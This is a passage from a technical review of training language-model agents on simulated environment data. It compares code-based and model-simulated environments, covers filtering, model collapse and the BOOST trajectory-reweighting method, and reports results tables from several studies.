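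The code still has errors. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of the 100 environments it reviewed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in 83%. According to these reviews, 11% to 14% of tasks were impossible to complete. Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs, and about 4% of training episodes ran into an environment error. Bugs also differ from drift because the program makes the same mistake at turn 2 and at turn 20, and it does not lose a saved change as the episode gets longer.

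Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes on the same tasks and tools, once in their code environments and once with GPT-5 simulating the tools' responses. They tested the agents on three benchmarks not used in training. The agents trained in the code environments had the higher overall score in all nine comparisons.

Code environments also provide a better reward, because the judge can inspect the database as well as the transcript, and this may matter more than the better observations. When Wang and colleagues kept the same code environments but showed the judge only the transcript, much of the advantage disappeared. The scores below are percentages on tau2-bench and on BFCLv3, a test of whether models call tools correctly.

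| Benchmark and agent size | GPT-5 as simulator | Code, judge sees transcript only | Code, judge also sees database changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| tau2-bench, 4B | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| tau2-bench, 8B | 31.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| tau2-bench, 14B | 31.4 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

When the judge reads only the transcript, the code environments beat the simulator in two of these six cases and lose in four. The consistent state seems to help mainly by showing whether the agent completed the task. But the benchmarks measure the trained agent, not the accuracy of the observations, so they can't show how far GPT-5's answers drifted.

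A compromise is to use code for most turns and a language model for the rest. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 generated websites, including shops, banks and clinics. Code handles most actions, such as following a link or scrolling, because they don't change stored data. The designers mark the few actions that do, such as placing an order, and only these call a language model, which proposes a change to the database. A program checks that the action is allowed, that the change affects only permitted fields and that the database remains consistent. If the change fails any of these checks, the data stays as it was. The website then builds its next page from the database, so the agent can't see a confirmation for an order that the database doesn't contain.

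They compared four simulators by how closely each matched a reference run of the same generated websites.

| Simulator | Match with reference | Model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers every turn | 97.1% | 17.8 |
| Code only, with no changes to stored data | 71.5% | none |
| Language model writes marked changes, unchecked | 88.2% | 2.3 |
| Language model writes marked changes, checked | 96.3% | about 2 |

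The checked version is nearly as accurate as a language model that answers every turn, and it runs 1,820 episodes an hour instead of 210. The check reduces the share of changes that break a database rule from 10.7% to 2.8%.

The high score in the first row is surprising because prompted simulators did poorly elsewhere. The test may have been easier, since each website has only 15 to 30 pages and the reference is the generated site itself. The model also does much better when it answers every turn than when it writes only the marked changes, which is odd because neither version has a check. The two simulators may have received different information. The comparison is good evidence that checking the changes helps, but weak evidence that a language model can simulate a real website with 97% accuracy.

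The generated websites also needed many repairs before use. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed on the original sites. Some sites lacked a button that the task required, and others linked to pages that did not exist. Automatic checks and repairs, which took about 18 minutes per site, raised the figure to 94.8%.

Code-based environments avoid much of the drift within an episode, but they serve a different purpose from a simulated WebShop. The shops and banks in these experiments are invented, so the actions can't be replayed in a real environment. If a generated bank accepts transfers that a real bank would refuse, it does so consistently, and the mistake won't show up in the database or the checks.

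### Recording more kinds of behaviour

A developer who trains a simulator must also choose which agents' actions to record. In Li and colleagues' SciWorld experiment, the mixed recordings came in equal parts from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The main gain was for GPT-4o-mini, whose consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

The ratios for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B did not change. Claude's ratio dropped from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the new training data included Claude's own trajectories. The average across the four recorded agents fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

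The mixed recordings also made the simulator more generous. These are the average success rates for the four agents that were not in the mix:

| Training data | Success in the simulator | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Four agents | 43.5% | 33.7% |

The first simulator reported fewer successes than the replays produced. The second reported more, and more than a fifth of its simulated successes must have been false. A developer who keeps only successful episodes would therefore get more data from the second simulator, but also more episodes that do not work. The consistency ratio does not show this change because it does not include the success rate inside the simulator.

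Training the simulator on more data also improved its one-step accuracy. The improvement slowed after about 20,000 trajectories in the three text games, but continued up to about 70,000 in WebShop. Anyone who can record 70,000 real WebShop trajectories already has plenty of real training data, so a simulator is worth this effort only if it will be used for many more episodes than that.

The most useful recordings for self-simulated data are probably the agent's own early attempts in the real environment. They contain the wrong commands that this agent tends to try and the environment's real replies. A model that trains on those replies could learn to reject the commands when it plays the environment, which would target the errors that both roles share.

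### Which remedies keep one model in both roles

Several of these remedies are compatible with self-simulation, although the experiments described here did not test them with one model in both roles. Others replace the model, wholly or partly, as the simulator of the environment.

| Remedy | Can one model still play both roles? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the real results page from a recording | Yes, after the copied turns | Real recordings of each task |
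| Send searches to the real search engine | Partly | Access to the real system |
| Run short branches from recorded turns | Yes | Many branches end without a score |
| Stop when repeated predictions disagree | Yes | Several predictions per turn |
| Stop when two models disagree | No | A second model |
| Keep a worldbook and an episode state | Yes, with a program to check changes | About five model calls per reply |
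| Reuse earlier tool answers | Yes | Outdated answers after a change |
| Let the model write only marked changes | Partly, because code handles most turns | Building and repairing each website |
| Run the environment as code with a database | No | Bugs and impossible tasks |
| Train on recordings from several agents | Yes, if the same model learns both roles | Real episodes from each agent |

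## When fine-tuning on self-simulated data helps and when it harms

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether simulated data helps, because a trajectory with errors can still be worth training on and an accurate one can teach an agent nothing new. Researchers have to train one agent with the data and another without it, then compare the two in the real environment. Verma and colleagues did this with one model in both roles. Before they tried weighting the trajectories, they added the simulated ones to the recorded ones and counted them all equally. This lowered the agent's reward more often than it raised it. Data from much stronger models has given far better results, but those experiments differ from this one in several other ways too.

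### Training a model on its own simulations

Verma and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Twenty Questions and Car Dealer, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B on WebShop. Each model learned from data it had simulated itself. The tests used categories absent from training. For example, an agent might practise on fruits and tools, then have to identify musical instruments. The categories were 17 kinds of hidden object, 13 car brands and 37 types of product, and about 60% of them were used for training.

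Most experiments ran twice, once with all the training data ("high data") and once with a sample ("low data"). If the categories are about equal in size, the sample had roughly 360 shopping trips, 260 negotiations or 600 guessing games. Qwen was tested only with low data. The reward in WebShop depends on how well the purchase matches the request. In the two games, it is the number of questions or turns left when the agent succeeds.

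Each model trained with two offline methods. One was Monte Carlo return, which predicts the rewards that followed each action. The other was implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns the value of an action from the value of the history it leads to:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

ILQL fits $V$ to the better actions available at each turn rather than the average action, so value passes backwards through the episode one turn at a time.

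The table shows the average reward over 64 test episodes, first without and then with the simulated data. The number in brackets is the size of the change divided by its standard error. If it is well below 2, the change could easily be due to chance.

| Data and task | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|
| Low, WebShop (Qwen) | 0.23 → 0.28 (0.7) | 0.30 → 0.33 (0.5) |
| Low, WebShop (Llama) | 0.24 → 0.23 (0.4) | 0.30 → 0.27 (1.1) |
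| Low, Car Dealer | 26.73 → 31.08 (11.2) | 27.22 → 25.94 (1.3) |
| Low, Twenty Questions | 1.01 → 1.01 (0) | 0.38 → 0.45 (0.6) |
| High, WebShop (Llama) | 0.38 → 0.31 (2.5) | 0.31 → 0.27 (1.4) |
| High, Car Dealer | 32.27 → 35.09 (5.1) | 35.33 → 33.00 (2.1) |
| High, Twenty Questions | 2.22 → 2.19 (0.1) | 2.60 → 2.04 (2.0) |

Reward fell in eight of the 14 settings, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Under ILQL, it fell in five of seven settings. Verma and colleagues count four because their list omits the high-data Twenty Questions result.

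Only five of the changes reach about two standard errors. Two are gains, both in Car Dealer with Monte Carlo training. The other three are losses, all with the full training set, where the agent already had plenty of real examples. Llama's four WebShop results are all losses, averaging about 0.04. That average is more than twice its standard error if the four results are independent.

These standard errors cover only variation between test episodes, and a second training run might give a different result. Verma and colleagues also report an error of 0.00 for the Car Dealer average of 31.08, which looks wrong because a score that counts whole turns can't average 31.08 unless scores differ between episodes.

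The evidence that the training method matters is clearest in Car Dealer. At both data sizes, simulated negotiations helped with Monte Carlo training and hurt with ILQL. This may be because ILQL optimizes for the best outcomes, so a simulated buyer who accepts an unrealistic price could raise the estimated value of every turn that led to the deal. Verma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

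### When a stronger model writes the data

Li and colleagues got much more positive results in their Simia-SFT experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of seed and simulated trajectories, for example 5,000 of each for tau2-bench. The simulated data did about as well as the seeds on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection that includes WebShop, and better on tau2-bench. But the tau2-bench seeds were partly simulated, so that comparison is not a clean test against real data.

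The larger simulated sets widened the gap on most benchmarks. These are average scores before fine-tuning, after training on the seeds, and after training on the full simulated set:

| Benchmark and model | Before | Seeds | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| tau2-bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.0 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
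| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 |

WebShop is the exception. Fine-tuning on 15,000 simulated trajectories from WebShop and two other tasks gave no better results there than fine-tuning on a seed set with 351 WebShop trajectories. This fits the drops in Llama's WebShop performance and suggests that even GPT-5 and o4-mini could add little information about a shop whose catalogue they could not see.

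The OfficeBench gain for Qwen3-8B is partly an artefact of the untrained model's near-zero score, which Li and colleagues attribute to long, repetitive reasoning. When Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model in *Simulate to Generalize*, it scored 63.2% on tasks with two applications and 32.7% on tasks with three. After they trained it on the Simia data, it scored 61.3% and 31.1%, so the simulated data did not help that model in this set-up. Five of the seven models they tested got worse on the three-application tasks after training on the data, and only the two smallest improved.

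### A simulator that has learned the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues compared 1,000 real successes with 1,000 simulated ones. The same agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning, collected both sets, first in the real environment and then in the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers avoided using GPT-4o as the agent because the simulator had been trained on GPT-4o's recordings and might have just replayed them.

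Fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 simulated SciWorld trajectories worked as well as fine-tuning it on 1,000 real ones, and training on both sets together worked better than either alone. In WebShop, the simulated data was about as effective as the real data, and mixtures of the two gave the most consistent gains.

In WebShop, only about two-thirds as many purchases succeeded on replay as in the real shop, but the simulator's errors mostly made the agent fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. Almost as many shopping trips succeeded on replay as in the simulator, which suggests that most of the simulated successes were genuine. Keeping only the successes would therefore remove much of the damage, which may explain the WebShop result, although the developer has to run more episodes to collect 1,000 of them.

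The same filter would have failed with the prompted ALFWorld simulator, because almost all the successes it reported were false. The simulator in *From Word to World* had already been trained on tens of thousands of real trajectories, so the experiment shows that a good simulator can produce useful training data, but not that using one reduces the total amount of real data needed.

### Invented apps and real gains

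Apple researchers released *Environment-free Synthetic Data Generation for API-Calling Agents* in July 2026 and revised it that September as *Simulate to Generalize*. Its pipeline is closer to self-simulation because a single model, GLM-5.1, plays both the agent and the apps. The data is still teacher-written, though, because smaller Qwen models learn from it.

The pipeline starts from twelve domain names, such as finance and travel. Language models invent 65 apps with 1,062 functions, along with tasks for them. In one example, a user wants everything over $20 removed from a food-delivery cart. The simulated app lists five items, and the agent removes a ribeye and a salmon. When the agent reopens the cart, both are gone, the subtotal has dropped from $112.45 to $58.96, and the tax is correct for the new amount.

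A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each finished trajectory three times, and the pipeline kept the 13,506 that received at least two positive verdicts. Lee and colleagues had people check 200 of the verdicts, and these reviewers agreed with 95% of them.

After training on this data, Qwen3.5-9B went from 25.2% to 74.5% on AppWorld's normal test, although none of AppWorld's apps appeared in training. GLM-5.1 itself scores 86.5%. All seven Qwen models improved on both AppWorld and OfficeBench.

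Lee and colleagues also tested the same pipeline with a "stateless" simulator, which received only the current call and the function's description. After the agent removes the ribeye, such a simulator has no record of the removal.

| Test and model | Before | Stateless simulator | Simulator with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | 33.2 | 62.4 | 66.5 |
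| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.2 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3-14B | 69.1 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.2 |

(The OfficeBench figures are for tasks with two applications.)

Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing how inconsistent observations affect training. The simulator with history gave better results in all 28 combinations of model and test. On AppWorld, though, the stateless data still produced most of the improvement, including about two-thirds of it for Qwen3.5-9B. The models must have learned a lot from the teacher's actions even when the replies contradicted each other. On OfficeBench, where the two larger Qwen3 models were already fairly good, the same inconsistency made them worse than before training. The judge may also have rejected more of the stateless trajectories, which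 would have left the models trained on them with less data.

The full simulator made mistakes too. A language-model judge accepted 96.0% of its 26,716 replies from 1,000 successful trajectories, but only 88.7% of the replies that depended on an earlier change, such as the second look at the cart. If errors were independent, a 4% error rate over about 27 calls per trajectory would put at least one bad reply in two-thirds of the trajectories. A training set can evidently contain many flawed episodes and still be very useful.

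The judge can check only whether the replies are consistent, because there is no real food-delivery app to compare them with. This limitation may matter less here than in WebShop, because the agents are learning how to read a function's description, call it and use the result. These skills carry over to AppWorld even if no real app works exactly like the invented ones, whereas learning about products missing from WebShop's catalogue gives an agent no similar benefit.

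### Why the results differ

Compared with Verma and colleagues' study, the positive studies had stronger writers, more filtering, new tasks and usually more data. They also trained models by imitation, whereas BOOST's models learned to predict value. No experiment here replaces only the writer, switching from the agent's own model to a stronger one, with the same tasks, filter and training method, but several isolate smaller parts of the difference.

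**The strength of the teacher model**, which plays the agent when the training data is generated, matters less than might be expected among models that are already strong. Lee and colleagues replaced GLM-5.1 with the weaker GLM-4.7 as the agent and kept GLM-5.1 as the simulator. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on the resulting data, scored 68.2% on AppWorld's normal test, compared with 74.5% when GLM-5.1 played both roles and 25.2% before fine-tuning. The stronger teacher gave better results in 24 of 28 comparisons. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) also reports that agents trained in simulated web and phone interfaces can rival open-source agents trained on real ones, despite using weaker teachers.

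For Simia-SFT, Li and colleagues compared 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5 with 15,000 from o4-mini. The two sets worked about equally well on OfficeBench. On tau2-bench, the student model scored 30% on airline tasks and 40.2% on retail with GPT-5's data, but 20% and 28.7% with o4-mini's. With only 5,000 seeds, the same model scored 22% and 38.7%, higher on both than with o4-mini's data. The finding that simulated data beats an equal number of seeds on tau2-bench may therefore depend on which model wrote the data.

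A short calculation shows why a model's own data is a special case. Suppose a model writes trajectories with probability $p(\tau)$ and then trains to imitate them. The average push on its parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla p(\tau) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Training a model on its own unfiltered output teaches it nothing on average and adds random noise. The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and these effects cancel on average when the model generated the trajectories itself. A stronger model generates a different mix of trajectories, so training on its data moves the weaker model towards that mix. This argument only partly applies to BOOST's models, because they generated their data with extra instructions in the prompt and also learned from rewards, though those rewards came from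 simulated episodes too.

**Filtering** gives a model something to learn from its own data. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is 1 when the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise, imitating only the reported successes pushes the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\hat R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\hat R(\tau)\big]$$

This raises the success rate *in the simulator*, which includes false successes. The filter helps if true successes account for most of the increase.

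Verma and colleagues tested such a filter in the low-data settings. They had the model that wrote each trajectory also judge it, and discarded the ones it judged unsuccessful.

| Task and method | Recorded data only | All simulated data added | Judged successes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (Llama), Monte Carlo | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| WebShop (Llama), ILQL | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Car Dealer, Monte Carlo | 26.73 | 31.08 | 20.08 |
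| Car Dealer, ILQL | 27.22 | 25.94 | 22.58 |
| Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.18 |
| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Filtering more than doubled the reward in Twenty Questions with Monte Carlo training, but in Car Dealer the agent did worse than with no simulated data. A likely reason is that these methods also learn from failures. If the filter removes every simulated negotiation in which the buyer walked away, the rest make almost any sales approach look successful. The filter also reduces the amount of data, so its effects may not come only from the quality of the trajectories.

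**The amount of data** explains some of Simia-SFT's advantage, since its results improved as the simulated set grew. It doesn't explain the gains in *Simulate to Generalize*. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Nvidia's Nemotron data, which has about eleven times as many tokens as their own, the model reached only 31.9% on AppWorld's normal test.

**The range of tasks** has a separate effect. Lee and colleagues kept the training set for Qwen3.5-9B at 3,524 trajectories but varied the number of domains from three to twelve. The combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench rose from 62.5% to 67.7% as the number of domains grew. BOOST's simulated data has no new tasks, because every trajectory repeats the opening of a recorded one. This may be one reason the data added so little, especially with the full training set.

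A mismatch in action format can also be mistaken for a difference in data quality. Agents write Python in AppWorld and structured tool calls in OfficeBench. Lee and colleagues generated data in both formats and compared it with Simia data, which was written for OfficeBench. Training on the Simia data cut Qwen3-14B's AppWorld score from 33.2% to 6.5%. Much of that drop could come from learning the wrong action format, regardless of how accurate the simulated replies were.

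The type of environment is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Simulated WebShop data did not clearly beat real recordings in any of these studies, while data from invented apps and customer-service conversations often helped. But the WebShop data also had different writers, filters and numbers of tasks in each study.

### Training on the output again

A model trained on its own simulated data can generate a new set and train on that too. Errors in the first set may then affect the second, just as an early error within an episode affects later turns.

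Research on ordinary text gives some reason for concern. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text and lost rare content first, which the researchers called model collapse. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

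The basic mechanism appears even when the model is a bell curve. Suppose each round draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. The new curve has, on average, 99% of the previous curve's variance, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) shows that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. In its analysis of linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the previous data. If each round's data is instead added to all the earlier data, including the real data, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's error. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in the paper's experiments with small language models.

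BOOST adds simulated data to the recorded trajectories, so repeating BOOST would resemble accumulation. If each round added a simulated set as large as the recorded one, real trajectories would still make up 20% of the data after four rounds. But the guarantee for accumulation applies to random errors around a model that first learned from real data. A model that writes shop pages before it has seen much of the shop starts with systematic errors, such as accepting clicks on products that don't exist, and adding more of its pages repeats those errors.

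Filtering doesn't solve this if the same model judges success. Suppose 20% of a model's simulated episodes are real successes, 20% are failures it judges successful, and 60% are failures it recognizes. If the model is fine-tuned on the episodes it judges successful and learns to reproduce that mix, its real success rate rises from 20% to 50%, but it now judges every episode successful. A second round of filtering removes nothing, so the real rate stops improving.

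Later rounds of fine-tuning can even erase the gain. If each round replaces the previous data with a new random sample, the balance between true and false successes shifts by chance until only one kind remains. If the split starts even, each kind is equally likely to remain. The simulated success rate would stay at 100% throughout, so the developer would need replay or tests in the real environment to notice the shift.

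Verma and colleagues generated their data only once, as did Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues in the comparisons above. The closest evidence for agents comes from Mao and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent in a simulated WebShop and found that false successes more than tripled between the 30th and 75th updates. The simulator stayed fixed while the agent changed. When one model fills both roles, the roles share the same parameters, so each round of training can also change how the model simulates the environment, even if only the actions are training targets.

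## Weighting synthetic trajectories by their effect on real tasks

BOOST, a method from Verma and colleagues, gives every trajectory, recorded or self-simulated, a weight, whereas a filter keeps or drops the whole trajectory. BOOST adjusts the weights according to how they affect the model's performance on real data.

### From a trajectory to a weight

Before training starts, the unmodified language model reads each trajectory, real or simulated, and BOOST stores the model's internal state at the last token. This vector is the trajectory's embedding. A small network, the reweighting head, turns the embedding into a score $s_i$. The head has one hidden layer for the dialogue games and three for WebShop. A softmax then converts the scores in a training batch into weights:

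$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The policy trains on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\ell_i$ is the usual Monte Carlo or ILQL loss on trajectory $i$.

The weights in a batch always add up to 1. If a batch consists of four bad trajectories with equal scores, each still gets a weight of 1/4. BOOST can therefore only favour some trajectories over others in the same batch.

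Batches have eight trajectories in the dialogue games and four in WebShop with Monte Carlo training. For WebShop with ILQL, Verma and colleagues list a batch size of 1. A softmax over one trajectory always gives a weight of 1, so BOOST did no weighting in that setting unless the softmax ran over the 16 batches that the program combines for each update.

### Two policies and a penalty

BOOST has two nested problems:

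$$\min_\phi\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $\phi$ are the parameters of the reweighting head. The inner problem is to train the policy on the weighted mixture of real and simulated trajectories. The outer problem is to find weights that give the trained policy a low loss on a validation set of real trajectories. This validation loss is again the Monte Carlo or ILQL loss on recorded trajectories, so training with BOOST never measures how many purchases succeed.

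Solving this exactly would mean retraining the policy after every change to the weights. BOOST avoids that with a second, auxiliary policy $\psi$ and a penalty:

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi) - L_{\text{train}}(\psi,\phi)\big]$$

The auxiliary policy trains only on the weighted mixture, so its loss shows how well a policy can fit that data. The bracketed term measures how much worse the main policy fits it. The penalty keeps the main policy from fitting the validation set in a way that training on the mixture would never produce, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The two policies share one language model and differ only in their value heads, the small linear layers that predict reward.

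Each round has four phases:

1. Train the auxiliary policy on the weighted mixture for 20 or 32 steps.
2. Copy the auxiliary policy into the main policy.
3. Train the main policy for the same number of steps on the validation loss plus $\alpha$ times the weighted training loss.
4. Freeze both policies and update the reweighting head once.

A short derivation shows what the head learns in phase 4. With both policies frozen, the validation loss no longer depends on the weights, so only the bracket matters. Let $d_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\psi)$ be the difference between the two policies' losses on trajectory $i$. The slope of the objective with respect to that trajectory's score is

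$$\alpha\, w_i\,\Big(d_i - \sum_j w_j d_j\Big)$$

The update raises the score if $d_i$ is below the batch average. Suppose four trajectories have equal weights and each has a loss of 0.50 under the auxiliary policy. After phase 3, the main policy has a loss of 0.40 on the first and still 0.50 on the others. The first trajectory gains weight and the other three lose some. A trajectory therefore gains weight if learning from real validation data also makes the policy fit that trajectory better.

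This rule doesn't check whether a simulated page is accurate, so a high weight is not evidence of accuracy. A trajectory with an invented shirt can gain weight if its actions and rewards resemble those in real shopping trips.

### Keeping the training stable

Training two policies and a head against each other can easily go wrong, so Verma and colleagues take three precautions. They update only one component at a time (alternating updates), start the main policy from a copy of the auxiliary one (the warm start in phase 2), and give the head a lower learning rate than the policies. They tested every combination of these precautions in low-data WebShop with Monte Carlo training. The loss gap in the last column is the difference between the two policies' training losses, divided by the auxiliary policy's loss.

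| Alternating updates | Warm start | Slow head | Reward | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.433 | 0.005 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.405 | 0.012 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.269 | 0.445 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.209 | 0.463 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.207 | 0.106 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.365 | 0.096 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.233 | 1.941 |
| No | No | No | 0.196 | 1.895 |

The warm start matters most, raising average reward across the other settings from 0.23 to 0.35. Alternating updates raise the average from 0.25 to 0.33, and the slow head makes no difference on average. These averages are rough because the fifth row has a large standard error (0.145).

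This test probably used Qwen-3.5-9B, because the full version's reward matches the main result for that model. Qwen scored 0.28 when it trained on the simulated data without weights. Weighting with none of the three devices scored 0.196, so it may be worse than no weighting.

### The performance bound

Verma and colleagues also derive a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new tasks than on its training tasks. They measure performance by $T_z$, the expected number of turns the agent needs to complete task $z$, with a maximum of $H_{\max}$. For fixed weights, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

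$$\mathbb{E}[T_z] \;\le\; \sum_i w_i T_{z_i} \;+\; C_1 H_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} \;+\; \Delta_{\text{task}}$$

The left side is the average time on the real target tasks. The first term on the right is the weighted average time on the training tasks. The second grows as fine-tuning moves the policy $Q$ further from the pretrained one $P_0$, and shrinks as the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ grows. ($C_1$ is a constant.) The third, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$, is the largest possible difference, for any policy, between its average time on the target tasks and on the weighted mixture. Drift appears in this last term, because a simulated shop may let an agent finish in four turns where the real shop would take eight.

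The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four equal weights of 0.25 give $1/(4 \times 0.0625) = 4$. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $1/(0.49 + 0.03) = 1.92$, so the four trajectories count as about two equally weighted ones. Concentrating the weight on one apparently excellent trajectory in this way increases the second term of the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{4/1.92}$, or 1.44.

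Mild discounting reduces the effective sample size much less. The low-data WebShop experiments have roughly 360 real and 360 simulated trajectories, so the effective sample size is 720 at equal weights. Dropping the simulated trajectories leaves 360. Giving each of them half the weight of a real one leaves $1080^2/1800 = 648$. A developer who suspects drift can therefore halve the weight of every simulated trajectory and lose only a tenth of the effective sample size.

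Verma and colleagues don't calculate the bound's terms in any experiment, so the bound describes a trade-off but doesn't predict a score. It assumes fixed weights, whereas BOOST learns them from data. It also counts a simulated trajectory as a new sample even though that trajectory repeats a recorded task. The proof handles this overlap by treating the recorded tasks as given, which leaves $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ to account for any difference between those tasks and the target tasks.

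### What weighting adds

BOOST had the highest reward of the four methods tested in 11 of 14 settings, including all eight with little training data. The other three methods were unweighted training on real data, unweighted training on the mixture, and BOOST's weighting procedure applied to real data alone. This table compares BOOST with the last of these, which best shows what the simulated trajectories contribute. Each entry gives the reward from weighted real data, the reward from BOOST, and, in brackets, the size of the change divided by its standard error.

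| Data and task | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|
| Low, WebShop (Qwen) | 0.41 → 0.43 (0.4) | 0.33 → 0.40 (1.2) |
| Low, WebShop (Llama) | 0.32 → 0.40 (1.9) | 0.32 → 0.38 (1.7) |
| Low, Car Dealer | 36.28 → 40.92 (1.6) | 29.08 → 34.91 (1.9) |
| Low, Twenty Questions | 2.90 → 3.46 (1.8) | 0.51 → 0.53 (0.1) |
| High, WebShop (Llama) | 0.43 → 0.45 (0.5) | 0.41 → 0.36 (1.8) |
| High, Car Dealer | 41.31 → 41.42 (0.0) | 37.55 → 37.36 (0.1) |
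| High, Twenty Questions | 3.83 → 3.48 (1.1) | 5.38 → 5.83 (1.0) |

No single change reaches two standard errors. But all eight low-data changes are gains, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the settings were independent. Self-simulated data therefore probably helps when real data is scarce and the training procedure weights the simulated data. With the full training set, three changes are gains and three are losses, so weighting seems to stop the simulated data from doing harm without making it useful.

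Verma and colleagues also compared BOOST with three other ways to select data in the low-data settings. The binary filter relies on the model's own verdicts. The second method has Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, find poor simulated trajectories and lower their weights. ScaleBiO uses the same two-level training as BOOST but learns only two weights, one for all real trajectories and one for all simulated ones.

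| Task and method | Unweighted mixture | Binary filter | Claude's weights | ScaleBiO | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (Llama), Monte Carlo | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| WebShop (Llama), ILQL | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Car Dealer, Monte Carlo | 31.08 | 20.08 | 19.94 | 41.58 | 40.92 |
| Car Dealer, ILQL | 25.94 | 22.58 | 19.00 | 29.06 | 34.91 |
| Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo | 1.01 | 2.18 | 1.06 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
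| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

BOOST is best or joint best in five of the six. The weights Claude assigned barely changed the WebShop results and made the car seller much worse. One possible reason is that a judge that sees only the text rewards coherent, well-written negotiations, which may not be the ones that teach an agent to sell to the benchmark's buyer.

ScaleBiO uses only two weights, yet it achieves more than half of BOOST's improvement over the unweighted mixture in five of the six settings. Verma and colleagues reasonably attribute BOOST's lead to its separate weights for individual trajectories, but most of the improvement over unweighted training must come from something the two methods share.

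### The role of the validation data

In phase 3, the main policy trains directly on the validation trajectories, which come from the same product types, car brands or kinds of object as the final test. The descriptions of the unweighted methods, the filter and Claude's weights mention no training on this data. Each round trains on the validation set again. Phase 2 overwrites the main policy's value heads in every round, but the language model that both policies share can retain what it learned.

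The validation set may also be large. Verma and colleagues call it "deliberately small", but their split assigns it 30% of the trajectories in the held-out categories, or about 12% of all recordings. For the low-data settings, they describe reducing only the training data. If the categories are about equal in size, this gives:

| Task | Real training trajectories, low data | Real validation trajectories |
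|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 360 | 240 |
| Car Dealer | 264 | 528 |
| Twenty Questions | 600 | 4,800 |

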